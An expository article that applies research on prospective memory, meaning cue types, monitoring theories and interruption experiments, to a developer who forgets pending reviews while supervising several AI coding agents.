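# Forgotten pending reviews when one person supervises several AI agents

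## What a deferred review is and how it gets forgotten

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser, with little human input. Most agents still sometimes need a person to allow a risky action, read finished work or correct a plan before much other work depends on it. The person is often busy with something else when the agent needs them. A deferred review is an approval, check or follow-up on agent work that the supervisor puts off but still intends to do. Whether it happens depends partly on prospective memory, the ability to remember to do something later, which psychologists have studied in earnest since about 1990.

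For example, a developer might be running four agents. Agent A has stopped to ask permission to change a database. Agent B has finished, and she needs to read its code. Agent C is still working, and she has told herself to look at its plan in ten minutes, before the agent builds much on it. Agent D is running normally and, as far as she knows, needs nothing. Meanwhile, she is tracking down a bug. This is her ongoing task, the work she does while the reviews wait. She owes three reviews, and only she knows about the one for C.

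People end up running several agents mainly because each one leaves them with time to fill. For *ParallelPilot* (2026), Long, Shi and colleagues interviewed 14 people at a research organisation who regularly run coding agents in parallel. The interviewees started extra sessions when they would otherwise have sat waiting for one agent to finish, and eight of the 14 said they usually ran three at once. For *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), Park, Arvi and colleagues watched 19 experienced developers work and asked them to draw their own routines. The developers distinguished "Wait" from "Monitor". While waiting, they left an agent running and turned to another agent, other work or, in one case, YouTube. In surveys cited by Wu, Wermke and colleagues in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), the share of developers who use agents rose from 31% in 2025 to 59% in April 2026, so the number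 of people in this position is growing.

### Remembering to remember

Prospective memory is remembering to carry out an intended action at the right later moment. *Remembrance of Things Future*, a review of research on forgotten tasks by NASA scientist R. Key Dismukes, explains that it differs from most other remembering because nobody prompts the person, as an exam question would, so they must "remember to remember".

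A review is deferred only if other work fills the delay before it. *A Meta-Analysis and Critical Review of Prospective Memory in Autism Spectrum Disorder* explains that without a delay, the task is closer to vigilance, because the person can keep the intention in mind throughout. A developer who watches agent C for ten minutes may lose concentration, but she has no deferred review to forget until she goes back to her bug.

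The check on C has five stages. First, she decides to look at the plan in ten minutes. Second, she holds that intention while she works on the bug, mostly without thinking about it. Third, she either remembers it or doesn't (psychologists disagree about how such intentions come back to mind). Fourth, if she remembers, she opens the window and reads the plan. Fifth, she marks the check as done, so that she neither repeats it nor keeps wondering about it.

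Authors divide this sequence differently. Dismukes lists encoding, retention and retrieval, the stages of any act of memory. Guzzardi, Menghini and colleagues (2024), in *Prospective memory in the developmental age*, treat the period in which the intention has to be remembered as a separate stage and end with an evaluation of the outcome. Koriat and Ben-Zur (1988), in *Remembering that I did it*, discuss the marking-done stage most fully and compare it to untying the knot in a handkerchief after the errand.

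Every intention also has what Dismukes calls a window of opportunity, which may be narrow or broad. C's is narrow, because checking the plan becomes less useful with every step the agent builds on it. B's is broad, because the supervisor can read the code at any time before it goes into use. The broad window is safer in that it gives the supervisor more time, but it also means there is no particular moment when they should read B's code.

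### Which agents give a cue

Researchers mainly classify intentions by the cue for acting on them. An event-based cue is an event that should bring the intention to mind, such as seeing the friend you have a message for, an example from Dismukes. A time-based cue is a clock time or an elapsed interval, such as the 20 minutes cookies need to bake.

| Agent | State | What the developer owes it | Available cue |
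|---|---|---|---|
| A | Stopped, needs permission to change a database | An answer | Event: the request |
| B | Finished | A reading of the code | Event: the notice that it has finished |
| C | Working | A check of the plan in ten minutes | Time only |
| D | Working normally | Nothing yet | Event if it finishes, fails or asks; none if it stalls |

C is the awkward case because nothing on the screen will change at the tenth minute. Dismukes describes a similar problem in the cockpit. When the fuel in an aircraft's tanks gets out of balance, the pilots run both engines from the fuller tank for some minutes and must keep checking the gauges to know when to switch back. They know only roughly how long this will take, and pilots report becoming absorbed in other tasks and forgetting to monitor the fuel adequately. An alarm helps in such cases because it turns a time-based task into an event-based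 one. The developer could set a timer for C, if she thinks of it when she decides to review C later.

A and B are better placed until she postpones them. Suppose A's request appears, she sees it, thinks "in a minute" and returns to the bug. The event that was meant to remind her has now happened, at a moment when she chose not to act. She now has a new intention, with its own cue. If she meant "when I have fixed this", the end of the bug hunt can be the event that reminds her. If she meant "in a minute", A is now in the same position as C. A request that stays in view may still remind her, but a notification that disappears after five seconds will not.

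D can change category without anyone deciding that it should. The developers Long and colleagues interviewed named four signals that most often made them step in: an agent had finished, needed clarification, had hit an error, or was taking unexpectedly long. The last signal differs from the others because no event marks it. When a deployment that should take two or three minutes is still running after ten, a person notices only by looking at the agent and knowing how long it should have taken.

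### Four ways to fail

The developer may never return to the review. Dismukes tells of a hospital technician who was about to add sodium chloride to an intravenous bag when a colleague called for help. When he went back to the bag a few minutes later, he left the ingredient out, and the patient developed a severe sodium deficiency. Interruptions commonly cause this kind of lapse, and so does absorption in a task. *When We Forget to Remember*, the Association for Psychological Science's summary of a later review by Dismukes, reports that a problem in the current task makes people prone to "cognitive tunneling", in which they forget to return to their other tasks. A stubborn bug is such a problem. The technician's omission came to light within hours because the patient fell ill, but if B's code seems to work, no one may ever discover that nobody read it. Such a silent drop, in which a deferred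 review never happens and no one notices, is the hardest failure to study.

She may also return too late. In a diary experiment that Dismukes reviews, participants had to telephone the researchers a week later; all of them eventually remembered, but some called after the agreed time. The harm from a late review varies a good deal between agents. If she answers A late, it sits idle, which one of Long and colleagues' interviewees called "wasting my agent's time". If she checks C late, it may have spent half an hour carrying out a bad plan, which turns a two-minute check into a repair job. Reading B late may do no harm.

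Another possibility is that she comes back on time but no longer knows what she meant to check. Psychologists separate remembering *that* something is due from remembering *what* it was. Dismukes regards forgetting the "what" as the less frequent failure, since most intentions are as simple as buying milk. Agent reviews are often less simple. Suppose the developer wanted to look at C's plan because of a particular doubt, such as whether it would touch the customer records. Ten minutes later she sees a plan that reads well, does not remember the doubt, and lets the agent carry on. One developer told Long and colleagues that, after concentrating on a second window, they could neither remember nor find the instructions they had given the agent in the first. Forgetting the "what" may therefore not be the less frequent failure in agent reviews, although nobody has tested this. It is also hard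 for others to notice, because a review did take place.

Finally, she may believe that she has already done it. Koriat and Ben-Zur attribute this to how people keep track of planned acts. People can mark an act as done on completing it, by tearing up the note or by some mental equivalent, or they can work out afterwards whether they did it. Working it out afterwards is easy when the act leaves a trace, as when one can taste whether the coffee has sweetener in it. Their 25 young interviewees estimated the rate of such false beliefs at 3.5% for sweetening a drink and 13.2% for passing on information to someone. These are people's guesses about their own errors, so only the contrast deserves much weight, but it also applies to supervising agents. Approving A's request leaves a trace because the agent resumes work, while reading B's code leaves none unless the developer records it. Koriat and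 Ben-Zur add that people confuse acts they have imagined with acts they have performed, usually by believing that they have done something they only imagined. Having several similar windows and sets of changes would seem to make this confusion more likely.

The opposite mistake is doing the task twice. This matters a great deal with medicine, the example that *Individual differences in prospective memory* (2019) uses, but reviewing code twice usually wastes only a few minutes.

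### What only looks like forgetting

People usually fail to carry out plans for reasons other than forgetting. In *Why do we forget?* (Haas, Hering and colleagues, 2026), 102 distance-learning students entered two plans for the next day into a smartphone diary each evening, in two five-day periods. The following evening, they saw their entries again and reported whether they had carried out each plan and, if not, why. They did not carry out 565 of 1,823 plans. They said they had forgotten 54 of these, just under 10%, and had rescheduled or dropped 190 for something more important. Lack of time and lack of energy or motivation were also more common reasons than forgetting. In a second set of data, forgetting accounted for 13.7% of 131 unfulfilled plans.

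Older studies often report that about half of everyday memory failures involve forgetting to do something planned. This does not conflict with the 10% figure, because those studies asked people to write down only what they felt they had forgotten. The 10% does not transfer directly to agents, because the diary covered next-day plans such as paying a bill, and people may prefer to say they rescheduled a plan than that they forgot it. Still, a missing review on its own is weak evidence that anybody forgot it, and four other explanations need to be ruled out.

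The developer may know about every pending review, such as B's code and six other finished pieces, but have no time to do them. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% of the 202 developers who answered a question about this agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce. A reminder does not help a developer in this position, who needs fewer agents or more reviewers.

A supervisor may have chosen, wisely or not, to skip a review. Developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) admitted giving agents "unrestricted" autonomy and scrutinizing them less when building prototypes and other software from scratch, where little existing code depended on the result.

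A developer may never have seen an agent's alert. Before trying the tool that Long and colleagues built, 11 of 16 developers said they missed changes in their agents' status. Missing an alert overlaps with forgetting. *Individual differences in prospective memory* counts failing to notice the medicine bottle on the counter as a standard failure of prospective memory, and a developer who always means to answer her agents has, in a sense, an intention that the unseen alert should have triggered. In practice, it is useful to distinguish an alert she never saw from one she saw and put off. A more prominent alert might prevent the first problem but would do little for the second, because she had already noticed the alert. Long and colleagues' interviewees describe coming across agents that had been waiting for an answer, but their accounts usually do not make clear which of the two had happened.

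Or she remembered to return to A promptly but pressed "approve" without reading. In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers, 64% said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The figure was 61% even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote.

These cases can turn into one another. She may know in the morning that B's code is waiting for review and have forgotten it by evening. If someone asks her about it on Friday, she may sincerely say that she never had the time.

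### What nobody has counted

No known study directly measures how often supervisors of AI agents forget a deferred review. *PM-Bench* (2026), the closest by name, tests whether language-model agents themselves remember to act on postponed instructions. Wu and colleagues studied how closely developers examine the actions they approve, not whether they remember to return to a review they put off.

Forgotten intentions are hard to count partly because a researcher must first know that they existed. Haas and colleagues could count them because their students had written down their plans the evening before. Only 20% of Wu and colleagues' respondents reported logging or auditing agent actions, and even a perfect log of agent C would record only what C did, not that the developer intended to look at its plan in ten minutes.

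Several kinds of evidence bear on how deferred reviews are forgotten. In laboratory experiments, researchers assign the intention and can count every miss, though the postponed action may be as simple as pressing a key when a certain word appears. Simulated control rooms put several demands on a person at once, as agents do, and experiments on reminders test possible remedies. Hospital and e-mail records cover follow-ups that mattered to someone, but a lost one may have any of the causes above. Repository records and activity logs can show how long an agent's request went unanswered, but not why. The written rules of agent systems specify what happens when no answer comes, which determines whether a lapse only delays the work or widens the oversight gap, the difference between the reviews a system should receive and those it gets. Interviews and surveys come closest to showing why a review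 was missed, but people can report only the lapses they later discovered.

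## Theories of how a deferred task comes back to mind

After the developer puts off reading B's code and returns to her bug, she mostly stops thinking about B. Psychologists have argued for more than twenty years about what brings a deferred task back to mind. Their theories suggest different reasons why she might forget the review. She may have no attention to spare for B, or her other work may give her no reason to read the cue. Her usual response may come too quickly, or she may not look at the clock.

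Most of the argument rests on a kind of experiment that Gilles Einstein and Mark McDaniel introduced in 1990. *Evidence Accumulation Modeling of Event-Based Prospective Memory* (Strickland, Loft and Heathcote, 2021) describes the procedure. Participants work through a long series of easy trials, often deciding whether each string of letters forms a word, while also remembering an intention, such as pressing a special key whenever the syllable "tor" appears. Researchers count how many of these cues people respond to and compare how quickly participants answer the ordinary trials with and without the intention. Holding an intention often slows the ordinary answers. This slowing is called the monitoring cost, and the theories differ mainly over what causes it.

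### Attention kept in readiness

The psychologist Rebekah Smith proposed preparatory attention theory in 2003. *The Cost of Remembering to Remember in Event-Based Prospective Memory* (Smith, 2003) examined how successful remembering affects the work around it, a question earlier researchers had mostly left alone. In an experiment by Smith, summarised in *Dual pathways to prospective remembering* (McDaniel, Umanath and colleagues, 2015), people learned six words, then judged whether strings of letters were words and pressed a key whenever one of the six appeared. They became considerably slower at the judgements, and those who slowed down most caught the most of the learned words.

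According to this theory, a person reserves a little attention whenever she is in a situation where the cue might come. She uses this attention to check whether each new item is the cue, by comparing it with what she remembers of the intention, namely which events count and what she meant to do about them. If an item matches, she acts. If she has no attention to reserve, she treats the cue as just another item. The ongoing task draws on the same limited supply of attention, so remembering always takes some attention away from the task, however obvious the cue.

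One objection to this theory is that people who intend to give a friend a message don't spend the whole day on the lookout for the friend. Cohen et al. (2008), in *Number of cues influences the cost of remembering to remember*, recount that Smith and colleagues answered in 2007 that a person need not stay in this prepared state from the moment she forms the intention. That makes the theory more believable but also harder to refute, because an experimenter now has to show that people devoted no attention to the intention when the cue arrived, not just during most of the wait.

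### Cues that bring the intention back

In *Strategic and Automatic Processes in Prospective Memory Retrieval* (2000), McDaniel and Einstein proposed the multiprocess framework, in which people have more than one way to remember a deferred task. A person can watch for the cue, much as Smith describes, or rely on the situation she expects to be in to bring the intention back more or less automatically.

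The automatic route starts when a person forms the intention. If she is to press a key on seeing the word "rake", she stores a link between the word and the key press in long-term memory, then stops thinking about it. When "rake" later appears and she takes in its meaning, the link brings the key press to mind without effort, and she may feel that it just popped up. McDaniel and colleagues call this spontaneous retrieval.

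Whether a cue brings a deferred task back to mind depends on whether the person notices the right feature of the cue, which depends in turn on their ongoing task. A cue is focal if the ongoing task already makes the person attend to the features that matter. For example, if someone is deciding whether strings of letters are words and intends to press a key when "rake" appears, "rake" is a focal cue because they have to process it as a word. If they intend to press the key for any word beginning with "r", "rake" is a nonfocal cue because the task gives them no reason to think about first letters. In an example from Dismukes, people naming famous faces in photographs are better at remembering to respond to anyone called John than to any man with a pipe. The pipe is clearly visible, but they don't need to notice it to name the man.

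Automatic retrieval can still fail. It works better when the cue and the action are strongly linked. For example, people remember to say "steeple" more often than "sauce" when the cue is "church". In *Cue-focused and reflexive-associative processes in prospective memory*, dividing people's attention made them forget more often when the cue and action lacked such a link. Retrieval can also fail when the ongoing task is too demanding. *The effect of stress on prospective memory in robotic command and control* describes two experiments in which Harrison and colleagues encouraged people to rely on spontaneous retrieval while doing a second task. A moderately demanding second task did not interfere with retrieval, but generating random numbers did.

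### Whether focal cues cost anything

The two theories disagree most clearly about focal cues. Smith's theory holds that catching a focal cue always takes some attention, so performance on the ongoing task should suffer, while McDaniel and Einstein's holds that people can catch one without using any. According to *Boundary Conditions on Delayed Responding Theories of PM* (Ball et al., 2020), people usually catch most focal cues with negligible effect on the ongoing task, but they catch considerably fewer nonfocal cues and also slow down.

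This seems to support the multiprocess framework, but slowing is an imperfect measure of attention. *Distinct monitoring strategies underlie costs and performance in prospective memory* argues that a lack of slowing does not prove that nobody was monitoring, since some forms of monitoring may not slow people down. Researchers also sometimes find slowing with focal cues, but McDaniel and colleagues reply that laboratory conditions encourage monitoring. Participants know that the experimenter is interested in the extra task, and they usually wait only a few minutes for the cue, so they may watch for cues that would have reminded them anyway.

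Experimenters have tried to stop people monitoring for a cue and then tested whether they still remember the task. In one study that McDaniel and colleagues describe, the experimenters stressed the ongoing task and showed the cue only once, after more than 500 trials, when most people had stopped looking for it. People did well with a focal cue but very badly with a nonfocal one, which they caught only if they were monitoring shortly before it appeared.

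In another design, experimenters told people to press a key on seeing "writer", but only in a later task, and then slipped the word into the task before it. People responded to "writer" more slowly than to comparable words, as if something about it had caught their attention. A follow-up experiment occasionally interrupted its 82 participants to ask what they were thinking about. None mentioned their intention to respond to the cue before it appeared, but about 40% did just after it first appeared.

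Smith's theory could still hold if preparatory attention works without awareness, which McDaniel and colleagues accept is possible. This defense is weaker for the suspended intention, because people had no reason to prepare for a cue that did not yet count. The experiments are good evidence that a cue can bring an intention back to someone who is not looking out for it, but they do not show that this happens dependably. When the experimenters asked, about 60% of people who had just seen "writer" did not report thinking of what they were supposed to do with it.

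### Monitoring only where the cue is likely

*The Dynamic Multiprocess Framework* (Scullin, McDaniel and Shelton, 2013) argued that people switch between spontaneous retrieval and monitoring within a single task, whereas the original multiprocess framework led researchers to ask which of the two a given task used. *Looking for cues over time* (Laera, Del Missier and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this switching with someone who means to return a library book on the way home. An advertisement for books spontaneously reminds her of the task. The reminder leads her to start monitoring when it is useful, as she nears the library, by watching for the building and making sure that she has the book.

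The dynamic version also accounts for people who stop watching. Monitoring declines over successive trials, as it did in the 500-trial experiment, especially if no cue appears. Laera and colleagues review earlier studies in which people who knew roughly when the cue would come slowed down more and caught more cues.

Their own experiment fits the theory less well. In the first of two versions, 94 young adults did the word-or-not task while watching for two syllables, both nonfocal cues. In one block, they could press the space bar at any time to see how likely a cue was in the next few trials. For some people this likelihood rose steadily from 20% to 90% before a cue appeared, while for others it varied unpredictably, though 90% still meant that a cue was close. Both groups caught 89% of the cues when they could check the likelihood, up from 85% and 81% when they could not. But they checked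 about equally often throughout the wait, even when the likelihood rose predictably and they could have waited until the end to look. Knowing that a cue is coming seems to help people remember, but it does not necessarily make them better at choosing when to look.

### Waiting long enough for the intention to win

*Slow down and remember to remember!* (Heathcote, Loft and Remington, 2015) proposed delay theory, which holds that people who intend to do something later are slower at the ongoing task because they deliberately hold back their ordinary answers for a moment, so that the intention has time to come to mind first. Earlier theories all assumed that the intention takes mental resources away from the ongoing task.

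It relies on a model in which people collect evidence for each possible response until one of them has enough, and then give that response. Strickland and colleagues describe a version in which the time to respond is:

response time = (threshold − starting evidence) ÷ rate + time to see the item and press the key

The threshold is how much evidence a person requires before deciding, and it reflects caution. The rate is how fast the evidence builds up, and it reflects the mental capacity given to the decision. Holding an intention should lower the rate if it draws capacity away from the ongoing task, and raise the threshold if it only makes people more careful.

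This example uses invented numbers to show how the delay works, ignoring the time for seeing and pressing. Answering "word" takes 60 units of evidence, which arrive at 100 units a second, so the answer is ready in 0.6 seconds. Recognising "tor" takes 70 units at the same rate, or 0.7 seconds, so the person answers "word" first and misses the cue. If she waits for 80 units before answering "word", she recognises the cue a tenth of a second before that answer is ready, but every ordinary answer now takes 0.8 seconds, even though she processes the evidence as fast as before. With a focal cue, the evidence might arrive at 140 units a second and be complete in half a second, so she would not need to wait.

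Heathcote and colleagues fitted models of this kind to two new data sets and to two that earlier researchers had interpreted as showing a lower rate. Rates hardly changed, but thresholds consistently rose. In another data set, people mainly delayed the responses for items that might contain a cue, which makes sense if the delay is meant to give the intention time to come to mind.

Strickland, Loft, Heathcote and Remington then added the intended action to the model as a third response that competes with "word" and "not a word", and called the result Prospective Memory Decision Control. A person can also lower the threshold for the intended action. In the example, lowering it from 70 units to 55 would trigger the action at 0.55 seconds, before the ordinary answer. Or she can slow the ordinary answer only when she sees something that looks like a cue. At 80 units a second, "word" would take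 0.75 seconds and lose to the intended action. Neither adjustment delays the ordinary trials.

In two experiments with almost 4,000 trials per person, these adjustments, which slow people less, mattered more to remembering than the general delay did. The best predictor of who remembered most was how much people suppressed the ordinary answer when a cue appeared. Focal cues supplied evidence faster and led to more suppression, so people needed less delay. These results support delay theory as an explanation of why people slow down, but weaken it as an explanation of remembering, because most of what made people succeed did not slow them down.

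In *Proceeding with care for successful prospective memory*, Anderson, Rummel and McDaniel told some participants to answer the ongoing task carefully but not to look out for cues. These participants' response thresholds rose, yet they remembered no better than people with ordinary instructions and worse than people told to check for cues on every trial. Strickland and colleagues reply that telling people not to look may have cancelled any benefit of the extra caution. Loft and Remington had also reported in 2013 that brief delays in responding reduce the advantage of focal cues, which supports the view that nonfocal cues mostly need more time.

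These experiments have two limitations. In the decision-control studies, a cue appeared about once in every 15 trials, and Strickland and colleagues acknowledge that when cues are very rare, people may stop monitoring altogether, so that the intended action never enters the race. The ongoing tasks were also easy and may have left people with capacity to spare. In a demanding air traffic control simulation, Boag, Strickland and colleagues (2026, *Quantifying the effects of prospective memory and ongoing task difficulty*) found that when the intention was harder, people both took capacity away from the ongoing task and raised its thresholds. Smith's idea of a limited capacity therefore seems to hold once the work is hard enough, even if it does not explain the slowing in simple experiments.

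### Intentions that have only a clock

The theories described so far assume that a cue appears. The usual account of intentions tied to a time is the test-wait-test-exit model, which Harris and Wilkins proposed in 1982. A person tests whether the time has come, usually by looking at a clock. If it has not, she waits and tests again, and she stops when a test falls within the period when the action is due. If no test falls in that period, she misses the task or does it late, however well she remembers what it was.

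Efficient clock-checking is sparse at first and becomes frequent as the target time approaches. Laera and colleagues had people press a key every two minutes and let them bring up a clock for three seconds whenever they liked. People checked it more than four times as often in the last 30 seconds before the target time as in the first 30. They responded on time in 96% to 99% of cases, a better rate than in the syllable task. A time-based intention is therefore not necessarily harder to carry out than an event-based one, though these people had a short wait, an ongoing task chosen to be easy, and nothing else to remember.

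The model does not explain why a person makes the first test, or the next one. Nothing in her surroundings prompts it, so Laera and colleagues expect time-based tasks to need more self-initiated effort than event-based ones. Yet there is evidence that thoughts of a timed task often come to mind without deliberate effort. Kvavilashvili, in *Time-based Prospective Remembering*, had people phone the experimenter at an agreed time after a seven-day delay and record each occasion on which they thought of it. Automatic processes played a larger part than deliberate ones in bringing the task to mind. This is encouraging for errands a week away, because a week offers many chance reminders. Ten minutes offers far fewer, and a reminder in the third minute does not help her remember in the tenth unless it prompts her to start checking the clock.

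### Predictions for agents A, B and C

Nobody has tested these theories on people who supervise AI agents, so every statement below about the developer is a prediction.

While agent B is still working, a supervisor might decide to read its code as soon as it finishes. Her cue is the notice "agent finished". If she is going down her list of agents to see which one needs her, she has to read each status anyway, so the notice is a focal cue. Under the multiprocess framework, it should bring the review back to mind without her watching for it, provided she linked the two when she formed the intention. Smith would also expect her to remember, but with her other work slowed slightly. Under decision-control models, she has a good chance of remembering the review because the evidence for it arrives quickly.

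If agent D then runs into trouble, she may spend half an hour in its window working out why a test fails. B's notice appears in the corner of the screen with the same wording, but she does not need to read it to find D's fault, so the cue is now nonfocal. All the accounts predict more misses here, for different reasons. According to Smith, she will catch the notice only if she can spare attention from D, which she cannot do if the fault is hard enough. Under the dynamic framework, she might watch for B for the first few minutes and then stop, so a long-running agent should be easier to forget than a quick one. Under decision-control models, she may also see the notice, close it out of habit and carry on typing before she remembers that she meant to review B's work. Pausing before closing notices would help only in that last case.

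A sound or a striking colour might make up for a notice being nonfocal. Dismukes reports that people remember deferred tasks well when the cue is highly salient, even if the ongoing task is very demanding. But a cue stands out by differing from what surrounds it. If four agents all send the same chime for every small event, the chime that means "read B's code" should lose most of this advantage.

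For agent A, whose request she has already seen and put off, "when the test passes" is a good cue to choose while she is hunting the bug. The cue is focal because she will be looking at the test result anyway. The theories also apply once she returns to the request. Suppose she meant to refuse any change that touches the customer records. Approving is the practised response and refusing is the rare one, like pressing the special key in the experiments, so she may approve before she remembers that she meant to refuse. Decision-control models predict that slowing down at that point would help, but researchers have fitted them to decisions that take about a second, and reading a request takes longer.

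For C, she has only the computer's clock to go by. It is always in view, but she doesn't need to read it to fix a bug, and "15:42" means nothing to her unless she has already worked out that C is due then. She has to keep the test-wait-test-exit loop going herself. If she looks at the time every 20 minutes while absorbed in D, without regard to when C is due, and checking the plan is worth doing only in the five minutes after it falls due, she has a one in four chance of looking in time. She would need to look every five minutes to be sure, and the more D absorbs her, the less likely she is to do that.

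Keeping all three reviews in mind at once should hurt her performance, but the theories differ on how. Smith holds that each pending cue needs some readiness, so every added review should slow her work or make her more likely to miss the others. Under the multiprocess framework, several focal cues should add little burden as long as she can tell them apart. Agent notices tend to look alike, though, and a notice that has usually meant "nothing to do" is a weak reminder the one time it means "check the database change". Strickland and colleagues suggest that with long lists of cues, people may also forget that a particular item is a cue at all. She might then read B's notice carefully and take it only as news that B has finished.

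She would probably forget the check on C first. The notices from A and B might remind her while she is busy, but the check on C depends on her looking at the clock, which she is likely to stop doing when A, B and D all need her attention.

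## Laboratory experiments on cues, delays and forgetting

The theories predict which reviews a supervisor is most likely to forget, but not how often she will forget them. Laboratory experiments have measured error rates, but for tasks much simpler than reading an agent's code.

Before 1990, the few researchers who studied prospective memory mostly gave people errands, such as reminding the experimenter to make a telephone call at the end of a session. Dismukes notes that such studies allowed little experimental control, and an errand like this yields only one success or failure per person. In *Normal Aging and Prospective Memory*, Einstein and McDaniel (1990) introduced the ongoing-task design, which let them choose when the cue came and what people were doing at the time. In both of their experiments, older adults remembered the intention as well as younger adults did, despite doing worse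 on ordinary memory tests.

In later experiments, participants often spend a few minutes on an unrelated activity between learning the cue and starting the ongoing task, so that they stop rehearsing the intention. The researchers don't mention it again until the end, when they usually ask participants what they had to do. Those who can answer but did not act had forgotten that something was due.

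### Forgetting within forty seconds

In many of these experiments, people can act as soon as the cue appears. But a supervisor who sees A's request and thinks "in a minute" must remember it until she finishes what she is doing. Einstein, McDaniel and colleagues recreated this situation, with pilots and air traffic controllers in mind, in *Forgetting of Intentions in Demanding Situations Is Rapid* (2003). Forty students worked for 32 minutes through trivia questions, sums, synonyms and similar problems. A new problem appeared every five seconds, and the type of problem changed every minute. Eight times, the screen turned red for a second, which meant that the student should wait until the current type of problem ended, 5, 15 or 40 seconds later, and then press the slash key. During these delays, half of the students also had to listen to a stream of digits and click a counter whenever they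 heard two odd ones in a row.

Students without the digits remembered to press the key 92% of the time, and students with them 76%. The length of the delay, from 5 to 40 seconds, made no detectable difference. Everyone could say afterwards what the red screen meant.

The students had a full minute to press the key, but 95% of the presses came in the first five seconds. Most of those who missed that moment never pressed it. If the developer plans to answer A once she has fixed her bug, whether she does may depend largely on remembering in the few seconds after the fix. If she doesn't remember then, she will probably move on to her next job, with nothing there to remind her.

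Einstein and colleagues then tested two ways to help students remember to press the key. To keep the work demanding, they had every student hold six digits in memory. In one group of 40, they told half to keep repeating "task change—press key" to themselves. These students remembered 76% of the time, against 84% for the rest. In another group of 48, half had six seconds to picture the change of task and themselves pressing the key straight after it. Psychologists call such a plan an implementation intention, and it has helped people remember to take vitamins. The students who made this plan remembered 81% of the time, against 85% for the others. Neither difference was statistically significant, but a moderate benefit remains possible because each experiment had less than a 40% chance of detecting one. The researchers suspect that the plan failed partly because "the task changes" is not a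 concrete thing to look out for. For a developer, "when the test passes" is a more concrete cue than "when I have fixed this" because it names something they will see.

### Interruptions, breaks and switches

Two of the eight red screens in the first experiment came just before an interruption. A message sent the students to a folder of line drawings, which they compared for 15 seconds before returning to the same problems. The delay still lasted 40 seconds in total. Among students without the digits, the interruption cut the rate of remembering from 90% to 58%. Among students with the digits, the rate fell only from 75% to 70%, perhaps because they were already struggling to keep the intention in mind. The size of the drop is uncertain because each student had only two interruptions and the paper gives overall rates of 80% and 55%, which are not the averages of the rates for the two groups.

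The drop appeared again when McDaniel, Einstein and colleagues (2004), in *Delaying Execution of Intentions*, repeated the experiment with another 40 people, whose rate fell from 85% to 66%. A ten-second interruption did about as much harm as a twenty-second one.

People seem to worry about how long a delay lasts rather than what happens during it. McDaniel and colleagues asked 34 other students to imagine that, during a hurried exam, they thought of a point to add to an earlier answer but wanted to finish the current one first. The students expected to remember the point 90% of the time if finishing took 5 seconds and 63% if it took 40. The exam scenario is not the same as the red-screen experiments, but in those experiments forgetting depended on what happened during the wait, not on its length. A supervisor with the same intuition as the students would feel safe putting off a request for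 five seconds and would not allow for another agent interrupting her in that time.

An interruption can also help. McDaniel and colleagues cite an experiment in which people remembered better when the interruption came while the cue was on the screen. Interruptions do harm when they fall between forming the intention and acting on it. One explanation is that changing tasks uses up attention that people need to keep the intention in mind. Another is that people store the intention as a vague sense of having something to do, and doing anything new relieves that sense. If the second explanation is right, answering a question from D could leave the developer feeling that she had dealt with A, though nobody has tested this.

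In a second experiment with 48 students, McDaniel and colleagues showed half of them a small blue dot in the corner of the screen after each red screen. The dot signalled that they had something to remember, but not when to do it. Students without the dot remembered 94% of the time when they were not interrupted and 79% when they were. Those with the dot remembered 94% of the time without an interruption and 96% with one. The dot was on the screen for only four of the 32 minutes, and the researchers suggest that this kind of reminder has to be rare to work.

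A quiet moment may not be enough to remind a supervisor of a pending review. In *Breaks and Task Switches in Prospective Memory*, Finstad, Bink and colleagues (2006) asked 83 students to press a key whenever one of four words appeared in a long series of judgements about words and pictures. The students had an eight-second break before each set of judgements. They caught 60% of the words when the screen stayed blank during the break and 75% when it displayed a reminder, so they apparently did not use the free time to remind themselves.

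The researchers then ran two experiments in which some students had ten-second breaks and others had none, and some kept to one task while others switched between four.

| Students | No break, one task | No break, four tasks | Breaks, one task | Breaks, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run (64) | 59% | 42% | 39% | 30% |
| Second run (87) | 84% | 76% | 76% | 60% |

Breaks lowered the rate in both runs. Switching did too, although its effect was borderline in the first run. Finstad and colleagues suggest that people on a break set aside everything to do with the task, including the intention, and that when they return, the screen reminds them only of the task. Switching may lower the rate because an intention becomes tied to the work the person was doing when they formed it. If the developer is looking at her bug when she decides to read B's code, moving to D's window takes her away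 from the surroundings most likely to remind her.

### A cue in another room

Psychologists usually expect people to do better with event-based intentions than with time-based ones, because nothing prompts a person to act at a set time. In experiments reported in *Aging and Prospective Memory* (1995), older adults did worse than younger ones when they had to act at a set time, but not when they had to act in response to an event.

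A direct comparison by Laera and colleagues fits this expectation only under strict scoring. In the paper's table of averages, the source of the 96% to 99% given earlier, people did better with the clock than with the syllables. In the main analysis, which accepts only presses within three seconds of the target time, people scored 60% on the clock task and 84% with syllables they had no help predicting. The two clock figures probably differ because they treat small timing errors differently. If so, people nearly always remembered the task but were often a few seconds early or late, which would not matter for a check on agent C.

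The clock task also slowed other work less than the syllable task did. Ordinary answers took 0.67 seconds when people had nothing else to remember, 0.71 with the clock task and 0.79 with the syllable task. Presumably people can ignore a clock between checks, whereas any word might contain the syllable.

In a second version, which 142 people did online, Laera and colleagues compared focal cues (whole words) with nonfocal ones (syllables). People caught 90% of the focal cues but only 73% of the nonfocal ones, even though those waiting for a syllable checked the likelihood of a cue more often. They checked about three times every 30 seconds, compared with twice for those waiting for a word.

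In all these experiments the event appears on the screen that people are already watching. Loft, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Poorer event-based compared to time-based prospective memory*, moved it out of sight. Their 79 participants, mostly students, added up household bills in the "office" of a computerised house. Messages on a phone icon gave them chores to do in other rooms 3 to 10 minutes later, never more than two at a time. Some chores were due at a set time, such as stirring the soup, and others were due when an event occurred, such as emptying the washing machine when its light turned purple. Participants had to click on a room's icon to see the bathroom or the kitchen, and on a clock to see the time.

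As Loft and colleagues predicted, events were now harder. People completed 77% of the clock chores on time but only 65% of the event chores. The same people also took a standard clinical test, in which they solved word-search puzzles opposite an examiner. In one event task, for example, they had to sign their name when the examiner held up a red pen. They completed 95% of the event tasks in this test but only 78% of the clock tasks.

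The examiner put the red pen in front of participants, but nothing in the office changed when the washing machine's light turned purple. To notice the light, they had to remember to check the bathroom from time to time, without knowing when it would be worth looking. With the soup, they could see from the clock how long they had left. A second experiment with 20 younger and 25 older adults showed the same pattern: participants managed 52% of the clock chores and 39% of the event chores. The gap was too small to be reliable among the older adults alone, who managed few chores of either kind.

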